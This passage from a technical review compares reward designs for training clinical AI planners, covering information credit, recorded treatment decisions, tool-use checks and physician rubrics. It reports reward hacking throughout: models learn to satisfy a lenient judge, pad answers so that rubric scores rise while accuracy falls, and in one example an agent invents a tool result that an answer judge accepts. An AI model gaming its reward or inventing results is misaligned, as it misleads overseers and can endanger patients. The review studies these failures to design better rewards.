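Suppose three levels of severity are equally likely, so the entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An answer that rules out one level and leaves the other two equally likely lowers the entropy to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the credit for the question is 0.41. With $\lambda = 0.2$, that adds 0.08 to the reward, well above the penalty of 0.03 for asking a question. A repeated question gets no credit but still incurs the penalty.

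The formula can penalize a question for revealing that a patient may be severely ill. Suppose the planner assigns a 5% probability to the patient being severely ill rather than well, and a warning sign raises this to 50%. The question that revealed the sign gets a credit of −0.49 because uncertainty has increased. Further questions can recover the loss if they establish whether the patient is severely ill, because the credits in a run add up to the total fall in uncertainty. Murphy and Saenz also point out that the formula rewards learning about the patient even when the answer wouldn't change the treatment.

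They also tried a "decoupled" version that trains asking and deciding separately. In one phase, the model can only ask questions and is rewarded for making the hidden condition recoverable. In the other, it chooses an action based on the findings it has gathered. They tested every version using the original reward, with no credit for information.

| Pain task, 60 new cases | Average reward | High-risk reward | Near-best run found, high-risk | Near-best run found, moderate-risk | Questions |
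|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 50% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 33% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 50% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Decoupled, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 100% | 63% | 4.4 |
| Decoupled, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 50% | 74% | 5.0 |

The "near-best" columns give the share of patients for whom at least one of twelve runs came within 0.03 of the best procedure's reward, so they measure what the model can do rather than how reliably it does it.

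The best evidence for information credit comes from the 35 moderate-risk patients, where the share rose from 38% to 67%. Both figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The overall averages, 0.285 and 0.313, are close, and the ranges of individual runs overlap. The high-risk results are very weak evidence, since the 33% means that one of three outcome-only models failed on the single high-risk patient that the others could handle. Even with the credit, the models asked high-risk patients fewer than two questions on average.

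The decoupled version's lead on high-risk patients comes from one training run, at a checkpoint the researchers chose using the test cases, and the lead had disappeared by the end of training. The decoupled version also asked low-risk patients too many questions. At that checkpoint, it had a near-best run for 4% of low-risk patients, compared with 48% for another version.

The right amount of credit differed between tasks. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33, so its credit just exceeds the penalty for asking when $\lambda = 0.1$. The model asked 2.7 questions at that setting, close to the best procedure's 3.0, compared with 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.03$ and 4.1 at $\lambda = 0.2$. But the average reward was higher when the model asked too few questions (−0.010) than when it asked about the right number (−0.036). Murphy and Saenz attribute this to the task,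 in which even perfect questioning beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075.

In the refill task, information credit did not preserve the good habits the model had learned from SFT. After SFT, the model asked 2.8 questions and its reward on high-risk patients was 0.195. Outcome-only training cut these to 1.3 and 0.032, and adding the credit gave almost the same result (1.6 and 0.043). The overall average rose in both cases, from 0.318 to more than 0.41.

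Reinforcement learning did not make up for gaps in the SFT examples either. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the pain task, the model never tried emergency treatment, so there were no attempts to reward. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model tried it in 21% of runs. Training with information credit then raised the average high-risk reward from −0.285 to 0.092, but the number of high-risk patients with a near-best run fell from all 14 to two.

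All of these patients are synthetic, every finding is either present or absent, and no clinical expert has validated the values assigned to each action. The experiments can show how a reward changes a planner's behaviour, but not whether a trained planner would be safe.

### Agreement with recorded treatment decisions

Nobody can calculate the best procedure for a real patient, so developers often use the doctor's decision instead. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, using the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The agent starts with a one-line summary, requests facts such as the cancer's stage or a genetic marker, and has five turns to recommend a first drug treatment.

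GPT-5.2 then compares the run with the oncologist's documented plan and reasons. It gives 0 to 5 points each for information gathering, the choice of drugs (the regimen) and reasoning:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{regimen}} + r_{\text{reason}}}{15} - 0.2\,E - 0.4\,M.$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the agent made a formatting error, $M$ is 1 if it ran out of turns without a recommendation, and each is 0 otherwise. Scores of 3, 4 and 3 give a reward of 0.67, and so do scores of 4, 2 and 4, even though the agent chose worse drugs in the second run. Ordinary GRPO treats these two runs the same. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a variant called GDPO, which compares runs on each score separately before combining the results.

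They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 665 patients and tested it on 142 others.

| | Reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Gave a recommendation | Queries per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 9.0 |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 4.3 |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 11.2 |
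| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 38.4 |

The GDPO model's reward is 79.60% higher than the original model's and 18.82% higher than GPT-5.2's. The gain over the original model reflects large improvements on all three scores. Much of the gap with GPT-5.2 comes from the five-turn limit, which only the GDPO model had been trained under. GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 17% of runs, and the resulting penalties account for about two thirds of the gap. It also got no regimen points for those runs. Among runs with a recommendation, the average regimen score is about 3.5 for the GDPO model and 3.25 for GPT-5.2.

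Training and testing used different patients, but both used the documented choices of UCSF oncologists as the reference. A model can therefore raise its score by learning local habits. For example, the judge is instructed to treat two common drug combinations, CAPOX and FOLFOX, as clinically equivalent, but to deduct a little if the agent chooses the one the oncologist didn't without justifying it. If UCSF oncologists usually prescribe FOLFOX, a model that learns this gains points without making any patient better off. GPT-5.2 had no chance to learn this habit, and the agent was instructed to follow national guidelines.

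The same model, GPT-5.2, extracted the oncologists' plans from their notes and scored both the training runs and the test. With eight runs for each of 665 patients, the Llama model had more than 5,000 graded attempts from which to learn what GPT-5.2 scores highly, including any wording that raises the score. GPT-5.2 could also have been biased towards its own answers, which it graded too, but it still scored the trained model higher. A second judge, or oncologists who hadn't seen the recorded plans, could have shown whether the trained model chose better treatments or only ones that GPT-5.2 scores more highly.

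Four oncologists did the same task for 34 of the test patients. Their average reward was 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few patients. Their regimen score was 2.91 out of 5, against the model's 3.38. Chen and colleagues stress that several treatments can be defensible for one patient, so the model is more likely to have scored higher because it had learned what UCSF's records tend to contain than because it chooses drugs better than these oncologists do.

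The reward also leaves out some of what makes a treatment safe. The judge ignores doses because the records don't report them consistently, so a plan with the right drugs at the wrong dose can get full marks. Chen and colleagues excluded patients without a definite documented plan, who may be the hardest to treat. When the agent requests a fact that is missing from the record, the system returns the closest fact it has, so a planner trained this way gets little practice at noticing missing results.

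Recorded decisions are still a reasonable starting point, because experienced doctors made them for real patients and were responsible for the results. But rewarding agreement with them rewards repeating a mistake as much as repeating a good decision. In the infertility study, the specialists who reviewed the plans liked the recorded ones least.

### Complete tool use

RLTR, the planner-only training method of Li and colleagues, rewards complete tool use and ignores the final decision. A language model judges each run several times, and the reward is the share of times it finds the run complete. Repeated or faulty tool calls lower the reward, and a run in an invalid format gets −1.

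One of their examples shows why judging the tool calls can work better than judging the answer. A user asks for the difference in temperature between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up Beijing's temperature, makes up Shanghai's and subtracts. A judge of the final answer accepted it, while a judge of the tool calls detected that the agent had never looked up Shanghai. The same check would catch a clinical planner that reports a normal result from a scan it never ordered.

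To test the reward more widely, Li and colleagues had people label 925 runs as correct or incorrect. The tool-use reward matched the labels 74.6% of the time, and the final-answer reward matched them 65.3% of the time. The final-answer reward came from another language model judging without an answer key, so this result is not evidence against rewards based on known answers.

It is also weaker evidence for the tool-use reward than it looks. Li and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of approved runs that were correct with the share of correct runs that the reward approved. Together, the two measures imply that at least 70% of the runs were correct, so a reward that approved every run would have been right at least that often. They also imply that the tool-use reward rejected only about 42 incorrect runs, while the final-answer reward rejected about 91. The tool-use reward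 scored higher mainly because it rejected fewer correct runs. The test used a larger judge than training did, so the reward the planner received may have been less accurate.

The better argument for RLTR is that its planner led to more correct answers on questions with known answers. But that was a search task, where an extra lookup has almost no downside. The reward does not penalise a new tool call that adds little, and the number of calls rose during training. In a hospital, the same reward could favour a planner that orders every test plausibly connected to chest pain.

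### Simulated consultations with a combined reward

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) combined known answers with checks on the agent's steps. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases covering 81 conditions. The agent interviewed a patient played by a second copy of Gemini, then submitted a diagnosis, a care plan and notes.

Some patients hold back the decisive fact. In one case, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips says that she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug, lisinopril, only if the agent asks directly. The agent asked and correctly diagnosed a dangerous reaction to it. A separate set of cases trains the agent on patients who play down an emergency or refuse to go to hospital.

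At the end of a consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the run with the known diagnosis and the case details. It rates six areas from 1 to 5, which the reward rescales to between 0 and 1:

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}\,m + \tfrac{2}{9}\,d + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(h + c + n + s)\right) - \text{penalties}.$$

The letters stand for management, diagnosis, history-taking, communication, notes and conversational style. A conversation that scores 5 for diagnosis, 3 for management and 4 for everything else earns a reward of 2.17 out of 3 before penalties. Recommending something that could harm the patient subtracts 3 points, which would reduce this to −0.83. Long conversations also lose up to one point, because without that penalty the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

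The weights limit how much the diagnosis counts. Raising the diagnosis score from 1 to 5 adds 0.67, the same as raising all four scores for history-taking, communication, notes and style from 3 to 5. A wrong diagnosis would normally lower the management score as well, but the agent can still gain a good deal of reward by becoming more thorough and pleasant.

On new cases of the same kind, the share in which the agent gave a good list of possible diagnoses rose from 86% to 88% for ordinary patients and from 81% to 88% for difficult ones. Among the difficult patients, the agent missed warning signs in 31.5% of consultations, down from 45.5%. It sent patients to care that wasn't urgent enough about as often as before (4.5%, compared with 4.0% earlier). These tests used the training rubric, and Liévin and colleagues treat results from outside benchmarks as their main evidence.

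Results on two outside benchmarks with known diagnoses suggest that training modestly improved accuracy. On AgentClinic, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases from hospital records. On CRAFT-MD, it rose from 58.1% to 62.8% when the agent had to interview the patient and name the diagnosis itself. Liévin and colleagues report that none of these gains is statistically significant on its own, but all three are in the same direction. Accuracy hardly changed on CRAFT-MD when the agent received the full case and chose the diagnosis from a list. This is what one would expect if training had improved the agent's questioning more than its medical knowledge.

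Clinicians' preferences changed far more. In a blinded comparison of 97 cases, they preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6%, its information gathering in 90.7%, and its diagnostic assessment in 66%. Yet an automatic grader had given both versions nearly perfect scores for diagnosis on the wider set of cases (4.98 before training and 5.00 after). The clinicians may have valued clearer reasoning or a better ranking of the alternatives, which can help a doctor check the diagnosis. But a developer who saw only the 87.6% could overestimate how many more patients would get the right diagnosis.

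### Patient outcomes

None of these rewards depends on what happened to a patient. In ResidencyRL, the simulator doesn't model the effects of treatment, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the care plan instead. In the colon cancer study, no time passes and the agent's choices don't affect the patient's health.

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to treatment records for years. Liévin and colleagues list AI Clinician (2018), which learned to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs from past intensive care records. Such systems choose from a short list of treatments, which makes it easier to find past patients who received each one. A planner that writes its own questions and care plans will often propose something that no doctor tried on a similar patient, so the records contain no outcome for it.

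Outcome rewards are also poorly suited to GRPO, because it needs several runs of the same case and a real patient receives only one plan. If the man with the torn aorta dies after the right operation, no one can tell from his record that the other plan would have been worse.

Luck averages out over many patients, but detecting a benefit that is limited to a rare emergency takes a very large trial. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a torn aorta, and a planner that checks for it raises those patients' survival by 30 percentage points. Overall survival rises by only 0.3 points. If about 95% of all patients survive, a trial would need roughly 83,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial limited to patients with confirmed tears would need far fewer, but doctors would first have to find the tears.

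### What still needs human judgement

The clinical goal described earlier is the value of the correct action minus weighted terms for harm and burden. Each reward covers a different part of this goal.

| Reward based on | Correct action | Harm and burden | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known answer | Measured directly | Counted only if developers give them a price | The price, and whether the cases resemble real patients |
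| A recorded decision | Measured only if the doctor was right | Reflected in the doctor's own choice | Whether the doctor was right, and which alternatives are as good |
| The steps taken | Measured indirectly, through the evidence gathered | Counted when the reward penalises needless steps | Which steps a case needs |
| Patient outcome | Measured, but mixed with luck | Measured if the records include side effects and discomfort | How to weigh survival against side effects |

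The penalties for asking questions can determine whether a planner looks for a rare disease. In Murphy and Saenz's pain task, emergency treatment for the high-risk patient described above scored 0.95 before any penalty for questions, and admission scored 0.20. A question with a penalty of 0.03 is worth asking only if it has at least a 4% chance of changing that admission into emergency treatment. If one patient in a hundred had a torn aorta and a single question would reveal it, the "best procedure" would omit the question.

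The task applies the same penalty for every finding. That penalty is probably too high for a question about back pain, since most patients would happily answer one more question to rule out a 1% chance of a fatal condition. It may be too low for a CT scan, which involves radiation and sometimes a reaction to the dye. No reward in these studies accounts for how much discomfort and delay the patient would accept for a small chance of being saved.

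## Clinician-written rubrics as rewards

Clinicians can write some of their judgement down in advance as a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a weight. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the training program turns the verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator is the highest possible total, so an answer with every merit and no faults scores 1. Totals below zero usually count as zero.

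### Scoring an answer by hand

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

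Suppose one answer cites the man's weight and blood values, notes that they call for care, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving the full amount. Another does no calculation but recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction is safer.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
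| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes a severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |
| Total out of 22 | | 9 | 9 |

The cautious answer and the full-dose answer both score 0.41, although the full-dose answer recommends five times the dose. Different weights can give them different scores. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a fault at 0.9. With these weights, the cautious answer scores 0.49 and the full-dose answer 0.38, which is still a lot of reward for a potentially harmful dose.

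### HealthBench and agreement between physicians

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) lists the five qualities that the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following. A smaller set of 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians validated together, covers, for example, whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

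HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and uses real clinicians' chats. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, both benchmarks use physician-written rubrics, which also assess safety and whether the model directs people to a higher level of care when needed.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements, by 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians, of whether a reply met a consensus criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the reply-criterion pairs. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Their actual agreement of about 78% gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, well below that of the annotators who judged contact-centre plans. On a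 Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations, Hisada and colleagues found 75.6% agreement between two physicians and a kappa of 0.51.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of this disagreement, since physician identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked relevant context or used ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing context might therefore reduce disagreement, though only slightly, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

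GPT-4.1, HealthBench's automatic grader, matches physicians' judgments about as well as they match each other's. Its macro F1 is 0.71, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on rubrics, reports 0.65 for the average physician on the same test. Macro F1 gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.4.

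A rubric can also be wrong for a patient in another country. Hisada and colleagues compared a plain translation of HealthBench with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan, for example by changing emergency numbers and drug names. The adaptation reversed 17.7% of the verdicts on criteria whose text had changed, while repeating the grading reversed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would miss these errors. A planner trained on the translated criteria could still learn the wrong behavior from each error.

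In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8% on HealthBench, 31.6% on a harder subset and 92.8% on the consensus criteria. Newer evaluations penalise long replies, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.

### Training on rubrics

The method of Gunjal and colleagues has become the usual way to train on rubrics. Few clinician-written rubrics exist, so a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. GRPO then trains the policy model on groups of 16 answers per question, which GPT-4o-mini scores against the rubric. GPT-4o-mini can either check each criterion separately, with a formula combining the results, or read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation.

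The study compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others. The versions with rubrics used the single overall score.

| What the judge receives | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |
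| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but it made little difference whether physicians or a language model wrote them, as long as the language model had a good answer to work from. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it favours training on rubrics, whoever wrote them. In a separate science experiment, training on rubrics also beat training on plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers.

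### When the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, using model-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. One run used a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and the stronger judge did so on 92%.

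Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Under the weak judge, it also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger planner would not obviously be safer.

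The 65% covers only criteria whose verdict had changed, not all credited criteria, and it includes cases where an unreliable judge gave different verdicts on similar answers. HealthBench scores, which avoid this problem, were also better under the strong judge. Under the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

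Testing the judges on ordinary answers barely reveals this problem. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, the weak judge had a macro F1 of 76 out of 100 and the strong one had 80. This small difference mattered much more during training, because the model kept learning to write answers that the weak judge overrated.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

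- Partial credit (36%). The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion requires the calculation followed by the reduced dose. A judge that accepts the calculation alone raises the full-dose answer from 0.38 to 0.51 under the category weights, above the cautious answer's 0.49.
- Unstated content (35%). The judge infers something that the answer never states. For chest pain, the criterion might be to name a torn aorta as a possible cause, while the answer mentions only "other serious conditions".
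- Loose matching (29%). The judge accepts something related to what the criterion requires, such as a chest X-ray in place of a CT scan of the aorta.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduces the problem but will probably still make the same kinds of error.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

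Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward a bad answer if the rubric left something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On seven-point scales, again without rubrics, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The answers had almost tripled in length. The panel was instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which probably exaggerated the reversal. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, though, and the loss of accuracy matters however the panel weighs it.

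*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with criteria from physicians. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical questions, using the weighted sum as the reward, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

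Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model on 300 conversations, appropriateness dropped from 56 to 36 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The usual HealthBench score improved steadily, so a developer who followed only that score would have missed the decline.

One user's entire message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was to recommend care with enough urgency and without burying the referral in text. The other was to ask for the missing facts or give advice that depended on them.

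Appropriateness scores fell after training under all three graders, but by different amounts. They fell from 54.1 to 26.0 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main grader, from 78.0 to 69.8 under a grader from the same family as the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's macro F1 against physicians' verdicts is 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but no physician graded the trained model's answers.

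### How a sum can pay for a missed referral

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to summing the rubric scores. Suppose a man at home writes that he has sudden chest pain spreading to his back, and two answers are scored with the invented rubric below. Answer X gives only the emergency advice. Answer Y covers everything except calling an ambulance.

| Group | Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
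|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Tells him to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | No |
| Emergency | Lists warning signs | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | Tells him not to drive | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Names possible causes | 6 | No | Yes |
| Explanation | Describes likely tests | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explanation | Outlines treatments | 5 | No | Yes |
| | Score as a sum | | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| | Score by group | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

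Y has the higher total because its three easy paragraphs of explanation earn more points than it loses by omitting the ambulance. To fix this, the researchers propose ProRubric, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Y then loses all 24 points for the emergency group, and X scores higher.

Grouping also changes what a model gains by improving on one criterion. With a sum, listing the warning signs is always worth $8/40 = 0.20$. With groups, and assuming that the criteria succeed independently, the gain from raising the probability $p_i$ of meeting criterion $i$ is

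$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_k$ is the weight of the group, $W$ is the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. If the model recommends an ambulance 10% of the time and warns against driving 50% of the time, listing the warning signs is worth only $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.03$. If it always does both, the warning signs are worth 0.60.

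Before any training, the researchers tested which changes the summed reward favored by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. On a 100-point scale, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3, because no criterion ruled the test out.

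ProRubric penalizes needless tests by ending each group's description with a failure clause, a condition under which the whole group earns nothing. With these clauses, adding the test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, however, and naming an item still earned about as much. The drop from deletion was probably small in part because many of the original answers already earned nothing for the relevant group.

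ProRubric still adds the groups together. One real training rubric is for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original 32 criteria total 233 points, including 10 for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for merely repeating that the pain followed an accident. ProRubric sorts the criteria into four groups, and the one for recognising an emergency has 59 points. An answer that fails this group but passes the other three still scores 0.75, while one that passes only this group scores 0.25.

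### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to what rubrics leave out. In a sample of RubricHub's medical rubrics, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and under 9% went to criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Although clinicians can list the facts an answer should contain, they can't list every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not train a model on more balanced rubrics.

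*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the more direct experiments. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on answering the question asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
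| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria can't explain that gain, so additive scoring caused part of the loss. Strict grouping may not be the best fix, however. Asking the judge for one overall score is simpler and did just as well, as did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. Both alternatives avoid scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results.

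Missing criteria matter too. Adding one criterion to the sum, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much as grouping did. The comparison favors this criterion because it resembles the physicians' test and made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The criterion also mainly penalized padding. The judge was much more likely to mark it unmet when rubric terms were added to an answer, but hardly more likely when the key sentence was deleted.

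The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the best results came from acting on both. Even then, appropriateness reached only 43.1, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. ProRubric alone reached 36.8, and its answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs where it chose a winner, but GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's in 80%. It is therefore unclear whether training with ProRubric improved the answers overall.

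A stronger KL penalty protected appropriateness but limited learning. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which may be a better compromise than either extreme. With the plain sum, the same penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

Imitation did better than any of the rewards. The researchers used SFT on RubricHub's published answers, each with the best rubric score of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. A rubric may be safer for choosing good examples than for scoring thousands of attempts, because imitation does not train the model to find answers that the rubric overrates. The published answers may also have come from stronger models, which would give SFT an advantage unrelated to how it used the rubric. SFT also lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

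### From single answers to planners

Both studies score one written reply, but a planner acts over many steps. Researchers are extending rubrics to agents. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using expert-guided rubrics as a dense reward, which gives frequent feedback instead of a single score at the end.

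The weakness of summing rubric points should carry over to planners, because it comes from the formula and not from the length of the task. It could also do more harm, since a planner that orders an unnecessary scan exposes the patient to radiation, while a reply that mentions one wastes the reader's time. A planner's rubric therefore needs criteria against needless steps, with penalties that easy points can't offset. ResidencyRL's reward already penalizes harmful recommendations this way.

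Some of the judge's errors should be easier to avoid with a planner. A program can check the record of tool calls for whether the planner ordered a CT scan before treatment, so developers don't have to rely on a judge's reading of the summary. Developers can also combine rubrics with known answers, as in ResidencyRL. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which using fixed checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

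Grouping criteria is likely to work less well on long runs. If a planner meets each of six grouped criteria 70% of the time, independently, it meets all six only 12% of the time. There is then a 37% chance that no run in a set of eight earns any credit, in which case the set provides no training signal for GRPO. The researchers saw a related problem when they merged each rubric's criteria into a single group, as about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards.

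Physicians may also find a planner's choices harder to grade. Much of a clinical planner's work is deciding what to ask and when to refer. In the analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians disagreed most about whether a reply sought enough context (30.0% of cases), and they disagreed about emergency referrals in 25.8% of cases.

The content of a good rubric could depend on the format of the task. A model that can reply only once to "My baby has a fever" has to cover several possibilities, which encourages long answers. A planner could first ask how old the baby is, because a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care. One of the physicians' two criteria would credit that question. A checklist of thirty things a complete answer should mention would give it almost no credit, so clinicians would need to write criteria for the whole consultation.

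## Testing a fine-tuned planner against the domain goal

Suppose a developer trains the chest-pain planner on doctors' comparisons of plans, and other doctors then prefer its new plans to those it wrote before training 65% of the time. This shows that the planner has learned what doctors choose and can apply it to new cases, but not that more patients would get the right treatment. In the earlier example of torn aortas with a misleading ECG, doctors favoured the worse plan 60% of the time. If the planner learned that mistake, new doctors who make the same mistake would also prefer its plans.

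### What makes a test independent

A test is independent of training if the errors in the training labels can't also raise the test score. Developers can change four things to get closer to this:

- Different raters. Doctors from another hospital or specialty may not share the training raters' habits.
- Different criteria. Instead of asking which plan is better, a test can ask whether the plan would have revealed a torn aorta.
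- A different judge. A language model from another company may not reward the same wording.
- A measure closer to the patient. The test can use the confirmed diagnosis, the care the patient received or the patient's recovery instead of an opinion about the plan.

The last change matters most for the torn aorta, because a misleading ECG can fool doctors in every hospital.

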